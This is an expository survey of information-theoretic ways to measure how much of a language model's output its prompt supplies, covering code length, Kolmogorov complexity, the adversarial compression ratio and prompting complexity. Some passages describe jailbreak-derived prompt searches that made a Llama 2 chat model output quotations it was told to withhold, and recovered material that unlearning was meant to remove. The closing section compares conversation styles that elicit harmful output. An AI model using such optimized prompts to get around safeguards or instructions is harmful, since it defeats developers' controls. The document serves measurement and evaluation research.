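# Measuring in bits how much of an answer the prompt supplies

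## The problem and the units for measuring it

Researchers have proposed several ways to measure, in bits, how much of a language model's answer its prompt supplied. A language model is a program that continues text, and the prompt is the text it continues. A person can get almost any output from a capable model by putting that output into the prompt. If the prompt contains a proof of a theorem and an instruction to repeat it word for word, the model will return a correct proof, but nobody would credit it with proving the theorem. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) call such an instruction a "parrot" prompt. In their test, a model copied passages from its training data no more often than passages from outside it.

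So a correct output does not by itself show that the model could have found the target answer, meaning the text or result at issue. This hardly matters with a parrot prompt, because anyone can see the answer in the prompt, but most real prompts are harder to judge.

### From a bare question to a worked solution

*The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) uses a problem from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Cohen sees 300 birds at a lake on the first day, the number doubles on the second day, and it drops by 200 on the third. The answer is the total over the three days, 1300. A prompt might contain only the question. It might also give a correct first step, such as the 600 birds on the second day, or all three daily counts, leaving only the sum, or the answer itself.

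People who train models on hard problems build such ladders deliberately. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) has five rungs: feedback on a failed attempt, a comparison with the concepts in the correct solution, the high-level strategy, detailed guidance that may reveal most of the path but not the final answer, and a paraphrase of the whole solution. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) instead varies the share of a reference solution that the prompt reveals, showing either its opening stretch or the whole text with randomly chosen words blanked out. It also rewords the solutions so that the final answer never appears, which prevents the crudest form of parroting.

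Accuracy rose smoothly with the share of the solution revealed. In one family of models, unaided scores on GSM8K stayed at noise level until training compute reached 10²² floating-point operations. With half of the solution's words visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly a thousandth of that compute, scored above 7%. Help in the prompt can therefore substitute for a lot of training compute. But how much half a solution helps depends on how it is revealed. Accuracy climbed steadily as fewer words were blanked out, whereas when only the opening stretch was shown, it moved little until most of the solution was visible.

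The length of a hint is also a poor guide to how much of the answer it supplies. *Hint Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment that gave a model more and more episodes of a reasoning trace. Success with one number of episodes guaranteed success with one more on only 25–32% of the problems. On the rest, extra text could distract the model, and a few pivotal steps mattered more than the total. Human-written hints also vary in how much they help. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) reports that removing the hints from forty puzzles lowered accuracy by 10.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 15.0 points for Claude Opus 5.5. Nearly all of the loss came from puzzles with two or more hints, where accuracy fell by 23.5 and 26.3 points, while accuracy on puzzles with a single hint changed by at most 4.8 points. Forty puzzles is a small sample, but the pattern fits Pass's remark that a short hint can be decisive and a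 long prompt irrelevant or even harmful.

We therefore need a unit that depends on how the added text changes the model's chance of reaching the answer. Information theory provides such a unit, the bit.

### Tokens, probabilities and code length

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and it usually generates text by drawing the next token from those probabilities. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

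Suppose the target answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in turn. The product is 1/64. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so one takes the base-2 logarithm and flips the sign:

−log₂(1/2) − log₂(1/4) − log₂(1/8) = 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits.

The code length of a text z in a context p under a model is −log₂ P(z|p) bits, where P(z|p) is the probability that the model gives to z after p. Each additional bit halves the probability. An answer with a code length of 6 bits is as likely as six heads in a row from a fair coin, and one with a code length of 40 bits comes up about once in a trillion tries.

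The word "code" is literal, because a sender and a receiver who both hold the same model can use it to exchange text in very nearly that many binary digits. The method is arithmetic coding, which *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains step by step. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into slices, one per possible token, each as wide as that token's probability. The actual token's slice becomes the new interval, which the sender divides again for the next token. In the example, if the actual token's slice is always the leftmost, the interval shrinks to [0, 1/2), then [0, 1/8), then [0, 1/64). The six digits 000000 identify exactly that last interval. The receiver runs the same model, computes the same slices and recovers the tokens. When the probabilities are not powers of 1/2, the overhead is still under two bits for the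 whole message.

This is why a good predictor is a good compressor. A model that gives high probability to the text that actually occurs leaves a wide final interval, which takes few digits to name. Training a model also teaches it to compress, since the standard training loss is the average code length of the training text, up to the choice of logarithm base. Using Llama 2 7B with arithmetic coding, Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the general-purpose compressor gzip. On random data, the model's output was slightly larger than the input, because random data has no patterns to predict.

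Bits can also be used to limit how much help a model gets. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) let a small model, Claude Haiku, attempt a problem, ask the larger Claude Opus ten yes/no questions, and revise its attempt. Each reply carries at most one bit, so Opus contributes at most ten bits. A full Opus response to a GSM8K problem averages 195 tokens, or about 3,200 bits at roughly 17 bits per token. The 3,200-bit figure is an upper bound because it treats all of the roughly 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary as equally likely. A good predictor would encode the same response in far fewer bits, so the saving would be smaller.

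The researchers also ran the exchange with Haiku answering its own questions. On GSM8K problems that only the larger models had solved at first, Haiku corrected 23.3% with Opus replying and 19.1% with itself replying. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, it did better alone, 10.8% against 6.9%, though on only 34 problems. Much of the improvement therefore came from reconsidering the problems and would have happened without any help. Showing this requires a comparison run, and the baseline context is what the model receives in that run. It is usually the question without the added help, but here it also had to include the extra rounds of revision.

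Ten yes/no replies can distinguish 1,024 cases, which is enough to identify any AIME answer, a whole number from 0 to 999. A questioner who asked for the binary digits of the answer would have turned the exchange into a parrot prompt. Haiku asked about its solution strategy instead, but a small number of bits doesn't by itself show that the replies left out the answer. Rinberg and colleagues likewise give little weight to the multiple-choice results, because two bits are enough to name one of four options.

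### The shortest program

Code length is always relative to a model. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at a measure that seems to avoid this by allowing any computer program as a description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text z, written K(z), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints z and halts, on some fixed universal computer. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of ten thousand 1s in a row, which a one-line loop prints. The first million digits of π also have low complexity, though they look patternless. A long run of coin flips almost never has low complexity, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a description more than k bits shorter than itself.

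The conditional form K(z|p) is the length of the shortest program that prints z when it gets p as free input. The difference

K(z) − K(z|p)

is the number of bits that having p saves in describing z. *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010) attributes this definition of the information in one text about another to Kolmogorov. The quantity is the same in both directions up to a logarithmic term, as *Information Distance in Multiples* (2009) records, and so it goes by the name of algorithmic mutual information.

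Let z be a thousand coin flips, so K(z) is about 1,000 bits. If p contains the first 400 flips, a program still has to spell out the other 600, so p supplies about 400 bits. If p is unrelated to z, it supplies roughly none. If p is a parrot prompt, K(z|p) falls to the few bits needed for "copy the input", so p supplies essentially all of z. These are the results one would want, and Pass uses the difference K(z) − K(z|p) as the starting point for measuring how much a prompt contributes.

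Nobody can use algorithmic mutual information as it stands, because K, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, is uncomputable. Suppose some program could compute K for every string. Then a slightly longer program could search all strings in order and print the first one whose K is at least a million bits. That program needs only a fixed search routine plus the number one million, which takes 20 binary digits, so its total length might be a few thousand bits. But by the definition of K, no program shorter than a million bits can print that string. Any ordinary compressor gives an upper limit on K, once the size of its decompressor is added, but there is in general no way to tell how far the limit is above K. Algorithmic mutual information is a difference between two values of K, so an estimate that subtracts one upper limit from another can be too high or too low.

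K also depends on the choice of programming language. A compiler can translate programs from one general-purpose language into another, so switching languages changes K by at most the size of the compiler, which is the same for every text. This constant is negligible for long texts, but for a short proof, or the number 1300, it may be larger than the quantity being measured. The definition even allows a language in which a single instruction prints the proof. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore treat the theory as one about strings of growing length, and say that a statement of the form "K of this string is b" means little on its own.

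A further difficulty, perhaps the most serious for this purpose, is that K ignores running time, as Pass points out. A short program can list every possible text in order of length and stop at the first one that a proof checker accepts as a proof of a given theorem. The proof it finds therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity given the theorem, even if the search would take billions of years. A hint that cut the search from centuries to an afternoon would count for almost no bits. To address this, Pass replaces the universal computer with the language model itself, which makes the quantities computable, and adds a separate penalty for the model's thinking.

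### Paying for the model too

When a model is used to compress text, the compression rate depends on whether the model's own size is counted. Llama 2 7B compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, but that figure assumes the receiver already has the model. Sending the model too, at two bytes for each of its seven billion parameters, would add about 14 gigabytes, and Delétang and colleagues put the adjusted rate at 1,408.9%. The model's size far exceeds the savings on one gigabyte of text, but it would add little to the rate over many terabytes.

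The principle behind this adjustment is minimum description length, or MDL. Jorma Rissanen introduced it in 1978, according to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), together with its simplest form, the two-part code. The best account of some data is the one with the smallest sum

L(model) + L(data given model),

where L stands for length in bits. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates it with curves through a scatter of points. A straight line is cheap to describe but leaves large errors to spell out. A polynomial that passes through every point leaves no errors and costs a great deal to describe. The smallest sum usually lies somewhere in between. For models that assign probabilities, the second term is just the code length from before.

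The sum also accounts for text memorized in the weights rather than copied from the prompt. A "model" that stores the Wikipedia file and gives it probability 1 has a second term of zero, but its first term is as large as the file, so the total is no smaller. The first term is the weak point because, as Grünwald says, the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another, and there is no obvious right way to describe a neural network in bits. Some later work therefore uses an online code, which updates the predictor after each label and never sends the model.

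### Three questions

The measures built from these parts answer different questions, and it is easy to run them together.

One question is how short a prompt could be and still produce the target answer, even if no one has ever used that prompt. The adversarial compression ratio, which Cooper and colleagues examine, addresses this question. It divides the number of tokens in a text by the number in the shortest prompt that makes the model output the text exactly.

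Another is how much a given prompt helped compared with the baseline context. If a hint cuts the three-token answer above from 6 bits to 2, the hint has made that answer sixteen times as likely.

The remaining question is how many bits training must add before a skill appears. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on examples of a task.

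The answers can differ. If a model has memorised the Gettysburg Address, the shortest prompt that produces the speech is at most a few words long. Pasting in the full text and asking for a copy then adds little to a baseline context that already names the speech. For a random string of the same length, there is probably no short prompt, and the pasted text supplies practically everything. Neither case is much of a guide to how many training examples the model would need before it could, for example, write a decent speech of its own.

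Evaluators of model abilities care how much of an answer the prompt supplies because a model can fail a test while having the skill in latent form. Donoway and colleagues warn that people with few resources may be able to bring out such a skill with little data and compute. The question also matters to people who divide credit for AI-assisted work, because they currently have little to go on. *Extremal Chowla sets and their linear analogues* (2026), a mathematics paper written with an AI system, sets out the human and machine contributions component by component but does not treat an estimate like "approximately 80%" as a measurement.

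## The shortest prompt that produces a text

The length of the shortest prompt that produces a text is one measure of how much the prompt supplied. If a few tokens make a model output a long speech word for word, most of the speech presumably came from the model. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) based the adversarial compression ratio on this idea in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*. They wanted a definition of memorization that courts and regulators could use in disputes over copyrighted training data.

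A test of capability could take the same form, with a proof or a computer program in place of the training text. The model would get credit for the answer whenever some prompt shorter than the answer produces it. Memorized text is convenient for trying out the approach because people have some independent idea of what the result should be. For example, a model should pass on "To be, or not to be" if the line appears thousands of times in its training data, and fail on tomorrow's news.

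### The adversarial compression ratio

Let M be a model, and let M(x) be the text it outputs when given the prompt x. Schwarzschild and colleagues use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so each prompt has exactly one output. For a target text y, let x* be the shortest prompt with M(x*) = y. Then

ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|,

where the bars count tokens. If a quotation has 24 tokens and the shortest prompt that produces it has 6, the ratio is 4. If the shortest prompt has 30 tokens, the ratio is 0.8. A prompt has at least one token, so a text of three tokens can never score above 3. Longer texts have more room, and in the experiments some of them did reach higher ratios.

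The text counts as memorized when its ratio exceeds a threshold τ(y), which may depend on the text. Schwarzschild and colleagues set τ = 1 in their experiments, so the prompt only has to be shorter than the text. A stricter threshold is the ratio that an ordinary compressor such as gzip achieves on the same text. The compressor has not stored the text, so any reduction in length comes from the general regularity of the language. Far fewer texts passed when they set the threshold with SMAZ, a compressor for short strings. They leave the choice of threshold to regulators and litigators.

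The usual alternative is a completion test, where the tester gives the model the opening of a passage and checks whether it continues word for word. The tester has to decide how long the opening and the continuation should be, and a passage counts as not memorized even if its exact continuation is the model's second choice. A developer can also evade the test by slightly changing the model or its instructions. Another option is to accept any prompt that produces the text, but then every text counts as memorized, because a parrot prompt, which contains the text itself, would qualify. The length condition excludes parrot prompts because they are always longer than the text. A third definition compares models trained with and without the passage, but this requires training many models, which Schwarzschild and colleagues consider impractical for legal use.

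Schwarzschild and colleagues use a ratio of token counts, although code length would seem the more natural measure. They discuss code length as perplexity, which is the average code length per token on an exponential scale, and object that a developer can change it without changing what the model outputs. Suppose that at each of 100 tokens a model gives probability 0.9 to the correct token and 0.1 to a single rival. The code length is about 15 bits. If the developer divides the raw scores behind those probabilities by four, the correct token still comes first, so the greedy output stays the same. But the correct token's probability drops to about 0.63, and the code length rises to about 66 bits. A low code length may also only mean that a text is typical, because a good language model compresses nearly all ordinary prose. Schwarzschild and colleagues add that a ratio of token counts is easier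 to explain to people without technical training.

In a workshop abstract, Schwarzschild and colleagues describe a memorized text as one that a model can output from a prompt with "less information in it". Counting tokens is simple, but a prompt with fewer tokens does not always contain less information. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a freely chosen token can carry up to 15.6 bits, so a 5-token prompt can carry up to 78. A 20-token sentence that the model predicts at 3 bits per token has a code length of only 60 bits. If the prompt produced that sentence, the ratio of text to prompt would be 4 in tokens but could be as low as 0.77 in bits.

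### Searching for the shortest prompt

With the same vocabulary there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token prompts, too many to try. Schwarzschild and colleagues use a search they call MiniPrompt. It starts with five random tokens and runs an optimizer that repeatedly swaps tokens to make the target text more probable. The optimizer comes from research on jailbreaking, which looks for prompts that defeat a model's safety training. If the model outputs the target exactly, the search restarts with one fewer token. If the optimizer runs out of steps first, the search restarts with five more tokens.

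Suppose the search fails at 5 tokens, succeeds at 10, 9 and 8, and then fails at 7. The next length to try would be 12, which is longer than 8, so the search stops and reports 8. For a 24-token text, this gives a ratio of 3.

The 8-token prompt is enough to prove that the text is compressible, because it shows that the shortest prompt has at most 8 tokens and the true ratio is at least 3. The failure at 7 proves very little, since another random start might have succeeded, and the search never tried 6. MiniPrompt therefore reports an upper bound on |x*| and a lower bound on the true ratio, and a failed search can't show that a text is incompressible.

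If the optimizer misses a prompt that exists, this can change whether a text counts as memorized. Suppose a 15-token text has a shortest working prompt of 12 tokens, so its true ratio is 1.25. If the search fails at 5, 10 and 15 tokens, succeeds at 20, 19 and 18, and fails at 17, it reports 18 tokens and a ratio of 0.83, so the text counts as not memorized. The search gets 20% more steps each time the prompt grows, but each added token multiplies the number of possible prompts by the size of the vocabulary. Longer prompts may also offer more solutions, so it is hard to say in general at which lengths the search is most likely to fail.

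To check whether their results depended on the optimizer, Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the experiments with random search, which does not use the model's gradients. Random search found slightly worse prompts, but the differences between kinds of text were the same. This makes it less likely that the optimizer favors one kind of text, though both methods could miss much shorter prompts.

Even a better algorithm may not make the shortest prompt easy to find. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any prompt within a given length limit makes a transformer, the usual kind of language model, output a given answer exactly under greedy decoding. This holds even for a single question and answer. Anyone can check a proposed prompt quickly by running the model, but no known method can efficiently find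 a working prompt, or rule one out, in every case. The result concerns the worst case. For a closely related problem, they constructed a transformer that has a suitable prompt exactly when a certain logic puzzle has a solution. Nobody trains models like that, and real ones may be easier to search, but the theorem is a reason to doubt that anyone will find a fast general method for certifying a shortest prompt.

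The search is also slow. For models with fewer than seven billion parameters, it took a few minutes on one graphics card when the text was highly compressible and up to about ten hours when it was not. *Evaluating LLM Memorization Using Soft Token Sparsity* calls this inefficiency the method's key limitation and proposes a proxy that needs less compute. The proxy searches over soft prompts, which are lists of adjustable numbers fed to the model in place of tokens. Soft prompts are easier to optimize than tokens, although a person cannot type them.

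### Quotations, news and models trained to forget

Most of the tests used Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. For the version with 1.4 billion parameters, famous quotations had an average ratio of 1.17, and 47% had a ratio above 1. When ChatGPT paraphrased the 100 quotations, the average fell to 0.68 and the share above 1 fell to 11%. Schwarzschild and colleagues take this as a sign that the ratio measures memory for exact wording. The paraphrases with ratios above 1 are a slight problem for that interpretation, since ChatGPT had only just written them, though some may have stayed close to the original.

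Random sentences from Wikipedia articles in the Pile had an average ratio between that of the quotations and that of recent news. The sentences that passed were mostly strings that recur across the internet, such as a stock sentence identifying a historic apartment building in Indianapolis.

The search never found a prompt shorter than the target for two kinds of text. The first was 100 random token strings, each between 3 and 17 tokens long. The second was sentences from Associated Press articles published in November 2023, well after the models were trained.

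The random strings were almost certain to fail, whatever the models had stored, because there are too few short prompts for most strings to have one, just as there are too few short programs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, at most about one random string in 50,000 can have a prompt shorter than itself, so a sample of 100 was very unlikely to include one. The news sentences are a better test because ordinary English makes up a tiny fraction of all token strings, so there could be enough short prompts to cover it. Even so, failing to find short prompts does not prove that none exist, and Cooper and colleagues have since used the same procedure successfully on a 2026 quotation that Llama 2 could not have seen.

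Across four Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, both the average compression ratio and the share of quotations with a ratio above 1 rose with model size. This agrees with earlier work that used other definitions of memorization. But the comparison covers only famous quotations, so it doesn't show whether larger models had stored more of them or were easier to steer with strange prompts.

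The experiments on forgetting are the most relevant to capability, because in them a model stops giving an answer under ordinary prompts. The simplest experiment left the model unchanged. Schwarzschild and colleagues told a chat version of Llama 2 to abstain from giving famous quotes, and it refused to give them. The search then found a few extra tokens that made it give the same quotation anyway, nearly as few as it needed without the instruction. In a further check on five quotations, the average ratios for the two conditions were 6.54 and 4.74. The paper is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which condition, but all five quotations stayed above 1 in both. The ratios count only the added tokens, although the prompt also contained a fixed request for a famous quote, which narrows down the answer considerably.

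In another experiment they trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. They then tried to remove 5% of this material with further training that pushed the model away from the original answers. After 16 steps the model could not complete any of the targeted answers exactly. After 20 steps it described one fictional author's parents as an environmental scientist and an architect, though the original answer had them as a real estate agent and a doctor. Yet the search still compressed a considerable share of the answers the model was supposed to have forgotten. Since the authors are invented, the model could hardly have learned these answers anywhere else.

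The last case was a version of Llama 2 that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. The model still answered questions about the books correctly when asked in Russian. It also still tended to give correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones, though by a smaller margin than before. Using optimized prompts that contained no information about the true answers, Schwarzschild and colleagues got the original model to answer 57% of the Harry Potter items correctly and the retrained model to answer 50%. The share of Harry Potter text that they could compress also barely changed.

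The weakness of the search does little to undermine these results, because each claim is that a short prompt still exists, and finding one proves it. A better search could only have found more such prompts. If the same is true of skills, an evaluator who tries only ordinary questions may conclude that a model has lost an ability when a few odd tokens would restore it.

### The prompt as a program

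Finding odd tokens takes a specialist, and most people write prompts in ordinary language. In *Prompting Complexity*, Cosma (2026) therefore considers prompts that a person might plausibly write. The prompting complexity of a text t for a model f, written Ψ_f(t), is the length of the shortest plausible, human-readable prompt that makes f output exactly t. The model is fixed and instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests), and the decoding is deterministic.

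The definition adapts Kolmogorov complexity, with the prompt as the program and the model as the computer that interprets it. Strictly, the interpreter is the whole interface, which also includes the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, the template that wraps the user's message, and the decoding rule. Anything in the output that the prompt doesn't supply must come from this interface, mainly from what the model learned in training.

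Cosma explains the idea with two people, Alice and Bob, who write their emails with the same model. Alice writes rough notes, has the model expand them into a polished message and sends Bob the result. Suppose her notes and the request to expand them take 30 tokens, and the email has 300. If the model always expands the same prompt in the same way, she could have sent Bob the 30 tokens and let his copy of the model produce the email. The prompting complexity of her email is therefore at most 30 tokens. Her notes have to contain whatever the model can't predict, such as a new date for a meeting, while the model fills in the greeting and the courtesies.

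The example depends on the model having written the email. If Alice had written all 300 tokens herself, perhaps no short note would reproduce them exactly, because the note would have to specify any unexpected adjective she chose. A text can therefore have low prompting complexity because it resembles the model's own writing, as well as because the model has learned a lot about the subject.

The restriction to plausible prompts keeps the measure close to what users do. Without it, optimizers tend to produce unintelligible strings. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because the task, as usually stated, is ill-posed. Their method infers the prompt from the answer and samples prompts that are both effective and readable.

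For the same model and decoding rule, excluding implausible prompts can only make the shortest prompt longer or leave it unchanged. A text that five strange tokens can produce might need forty tokens of plain English. It would then have both a high compression ratio and a fairly high prompting complexity, without contradiction. The restriction also makes prompting complexity depend on where one draws the line between plausible and implausible text.

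Parrot prompts, which contain a text and ask the model to repeat it, count if they are readable, so they set an upper limit on prompting complexity. If the instruction "Repeat the following text" takes 5 tokens and the model copies reliably, a readable text of 300 tokens has a prompting complexity of at most 305. Kolmogorov complexity has a similar limit, because a program can always contain the text it prints. A value near the limit means that the model contributes almost nothing beyond copying.

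Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, prompting complexity is computable in principle. A model's context holds a limited number of tokens, so the number of possible prompts is finite. One could run the model on each plausible prompt in order of length and stop at the first that outputs the target. This procedure fails for general computer programs because some run forever and no method can identify all of them in advance, whereas a model with a finite context always stops. The search is still far from practical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, including implausible ones.

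Prompting complexity has no counterpart to the compiler argument, which makes Kolmogorov complexity roughly independent of the computer. No prompt of fixed length is known to turn one language model into another. Suppose one model has memorized a long poem and another was never trained on it. The first may need only the title as its prompt, while the second may need most of the poem, and the gap can grow with the poem's length. Cosma accepts this and calls the measure intentionally non-universal. A text that one model produces from a short prompt may require a long prompt with another model, or may even be inaccessible to it.

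Even an update to the same model can change the value. If Bob's copy is one version newer than Alice's, her notes may expand into a different email. Requiring the exact output is strict in such cases, and Cosma also defines measures for approximate outputs and for any output that meets a specification.

### Why the best prompt need not be short

Several studies of real language models have reported that short prompts work better than long ones. If that were generally true, a search could concentrate on short prompts. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, tested the idea in a setting small enough to try every prompt. Their prompts are strings of zeros and ones, so there are only 32,768 of length 15. They also use a different criterion, under which the best prompt is the one that gives the lowest average code length on sequences from some task, whether or not the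 model would output any particular sequence.

In one experiment, the predictor is trained on sequences of flips, each from one of two equally likely coins. The first coin lands heads with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.7. The task is to find a prompt that makes the predictor give heads a probability of 0.6. Neither coin has that probability, so the prompt must lead the predictor to assign 80% probability to the second coin and 20% to the first, since 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.6.

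A prompt of two heads and one tail, in a given order, has probability 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.032 under the first coin and 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.147 under the second. The predictor therefore assigns the second coin a probability of 0.147/0.179, or about 82%, and the next flip a 61.1% chance of heads. With five heads and five tails, that chance is 59.8%, which is closer to the 60% target. Neither prompt has 60% heads, although a person asked to prompt for a 60% coin would probably write one that does.

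When the goal is to predict only the next flip, the best prompt has length 3 for limits from 3 to 9, length 10 for limits from 10 to 34, and length 35 when the limit reaches 35. A researcher who raised the limit from 3 to 9 would find the same short prompt best every time and might reasonably conclude that longer prompts don't help. The loss in this example would be small, because many prompts come very close to the best one. But the best length never falls as the limit rises, and for some tasks the longest allowed prompt is best from the start. For example, the best prompt for making the same predictor expect the 70% coin consists entirely of heads and uses all the available length.

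Wenliang and colleagues suggest that the earlier reports of effective short prompts may partly reflect weak search. The number of possible prompts grows exponentially with length, so a fixed amount of search covers nearly all the very short ones and almost none of the long ones. The compression ratio has a related problem, although it is based on the shortest prompt that works at all. A search that misses shorter working prompts overestimates the required length, as with the 15-token text above. In both cases the reported length depends on search effort as well as on the model.

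They also tested real language models, GPT-2 and Gemma 3, after fine-tuning them on film reviews. They looked for prompts that made positive or negative reviews more predictable, and the best ones again tended to be very short. But here they could not try every prompt, only candidates written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so better long prompts may well exist.

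## When a short prompt is evidence about the model

A prompt that is shorter than the text it produces can seem to show that the rest of the text was in the model. Schwarzschild and colleagues make this inference about training text, writing that if a model can reproduce a phrase from fewer tokens than the phrase contains, the phrase "must be stored somehow within the weights". Their experiments on forgetting depend on this inference, and so would a compression test of capability.

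The paper mentions an exception. The prompt "count from 1 to 1000" has only a few tokens and can produce thousands, although the model presumably uses a rule for counting and has no stored copy of the list. The paper sets such prompts aside because it is mainly concerned with creative works. Someone who wants to know what a model can do would keep them, since counting is an ability. But a high ratio of output tokens to prompt tokens doesn't show whether the model has stored the text or learned a general rule, and it may not indicate either one. The prompt may contain more information than its token count suggests, or the text may be easy to elicit from any fluent model, even one that has never seen it.

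### Tokens and bits

Cooper and colleagues ran the compression search on Llama 2 13B with a line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." The line has 17 tokens, and the search found a 14-token prompt made of unrelated names and word fragments. The ratio is 17/14, or 1.21, so the line counts as memorized.

With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 14 freely chosen tokens can carry about 210 bits, or 15 each. English needs far fewer bits per token. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured the code length of English with four open models. With thousands of characters of context, it fell below half a bit per character for some kinds of text, which is about 2.4 bits per token at one model's 4.8 characters per token. A short quotation with nothing before it takes more bits per token, since the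 model has less context to predict from. But even at 8 bits per token, the Gretzky line would take only 136 bits, and the ratio in bits would be 0.65. For the ratio to reach 1, the line would have to take more than 12 bits per token, not far from the 15 for random tokens.

The 210 bits are an upper limit, because many prompts might work. If one random 14-token prompt in 2⁶⁰ produced the line, singling out a working prompt would take only about 60 bits. Nobody seems to have measured this fraction for the Gretzky line, but it can't be large unless the model already tends to produce the line after random text. Suppose the line's probability, averaged over all 14-token prompts, is 2⁻⁶⁰. Then at most one prompt in 2⁵⁹ can give the line a probability of 1/2 or more, because otherwise the average would be higher. Finding such a prompt takes at least 59 bits of selection and saves at most 60 bits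 of code length, so the search gains at most one bit. If the model has memorized the line, this should show up in the average probability, which doesn't depend on the search.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give an extreme example of a short prompt that contains a lot of information. They left each model unchanged and tuned a soft prompt of one vector until the model reproduced a chosen passage after it. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens, with at least 99% of the tokens correct. If the vector counts as one token, the ratio of passage length to prompt length is over 1,500.

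The vector has far more capacity than the passage needs, however. For the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, it has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. It shortened the code length of the longest passages this model reproduced, which had 512 tokens, by about 2,120 bits on average, a fifteenth of its capacity. Kuratov and colleagues found the same maximum length for old books that were probably in the training data and fan fiction posted after October 2024, so it made no difference whether the model could have seen the text. With random words, the maximum for the 8B model fell from 1,568 tokens to 792, but the saving in bits hardly changed, from about 4,870 to 4,540. The limit is therefore on bits, and the number of tokens depends on how predictable the text is.

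Token counts do support one rigorous argument, the one that explains why random strings fail the compression test. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are Vᵏ prompts of k tokens, so under deterministic decoding they can produce at most Vᵏ different outputs. There are Vⁿ strings of n tokens, so the share of them that k-token prompts can reach is at most

Vᵏ / Vⁿ = Vᵏ⁻ⁿ.

With Llama 2's vocabulary, there is only one 14-token prompt for about every 33 trillion 17-token strings. If someone drew a 17-token string at random and a 14-token prompt produced it, that would be strong evidence of a special connection between the string and the model.

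But quotations are not random token strings. At 8 bits per token, roughly 2¹³⁶ strings of 17 tokens are about as plausible as the Gretzky line. There are about 2¹⁵⁰ ten-token prompts, enough for each of those strings to have its own, whether or not the model has seen the string. The bound therefore gives almost no information about ordinary English, and we have to run the search to find out whether a short prompt exists.

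### Charging for a prompt by its predictability

One way to correct the units is to charge for each prompt by its code length, so that predictable words are cheap and gibberish is expensive. Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, do this for whole conversations. They want to know how much effort a user needs to get harmful output from a model. Let u₁, …, uₙ be the user's messages, and let hᵢ₋₁ be everything that either side has written before message i. They define the conversational complexity as the Kolmogorov complexity of the user's messages, with the user in the role of the computer. Since nobody can compute that, they estimate it as

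CC = −Σᵢ log₂ p_L(uᵢ | hᵢ₋₁),

where p_L is the probability under some reference language model L. The model's replies cost nothing and serve as context. In one of their examples, a user asks for the capital of France and then asks for "its" population. The two questions take up 424 bits as plain characters. The second should be easy to predict once the conversation is about Paris, so it adds little to the complexity.

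The minimum conversational complexity of an output is the lowest conversational complexity of any conversation that leads to it. It resembles Cosma's prompting complexity, except that it adds bits for unusual wording, while Cosma excludes implausible prompts altogether.

To show how length and complexity can disagree, Burden and colleagues compare three illustrative conversations that lead to the same harmful output. One wraps the request in a long fictional scenario. Another is a short string of seemingly random characters, and the third is a brief exchange that opens with an innocent-sounding appeal for help. Their estimates, in bits, are:

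| Conversation | Raw length | zlib compressor | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long fictional scenario | 2,224 | 1,480 | 354 | 313 | 352 |
| String of odd characters | 128 | 128 | 108 | 115 | 134 |
| Brief two-step exchange | 504 | 408 | 103 | 100 | 115 |

The string of odd characters is the shortest of the prompts that produce the output. But all three language models give the two-step exchange the lowest code length, although its text is about four times as long. Under Llama 2, the odd string's code is longer than the raw string, much as happens with random data. The size of the difference is less certain than the order. The exchange takes 5 fewer bits than the string under GPT-2 and 19 fewer under Llama 2, which makes it 32 times or about 500,000 times as probable.

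The correction matters much less for prompts that people type. Burden and colleagues also analyzed conversations in which people had tried to get harmful replies from models made by Anthropic. In a sample of 5,000, the correlation between length and complexity was 0.949. Length is therefore a good stand-in for complexity when a person writes the prompt in ordinary language, but a poor one for the strings of odd characters that the compression search tends to produce.

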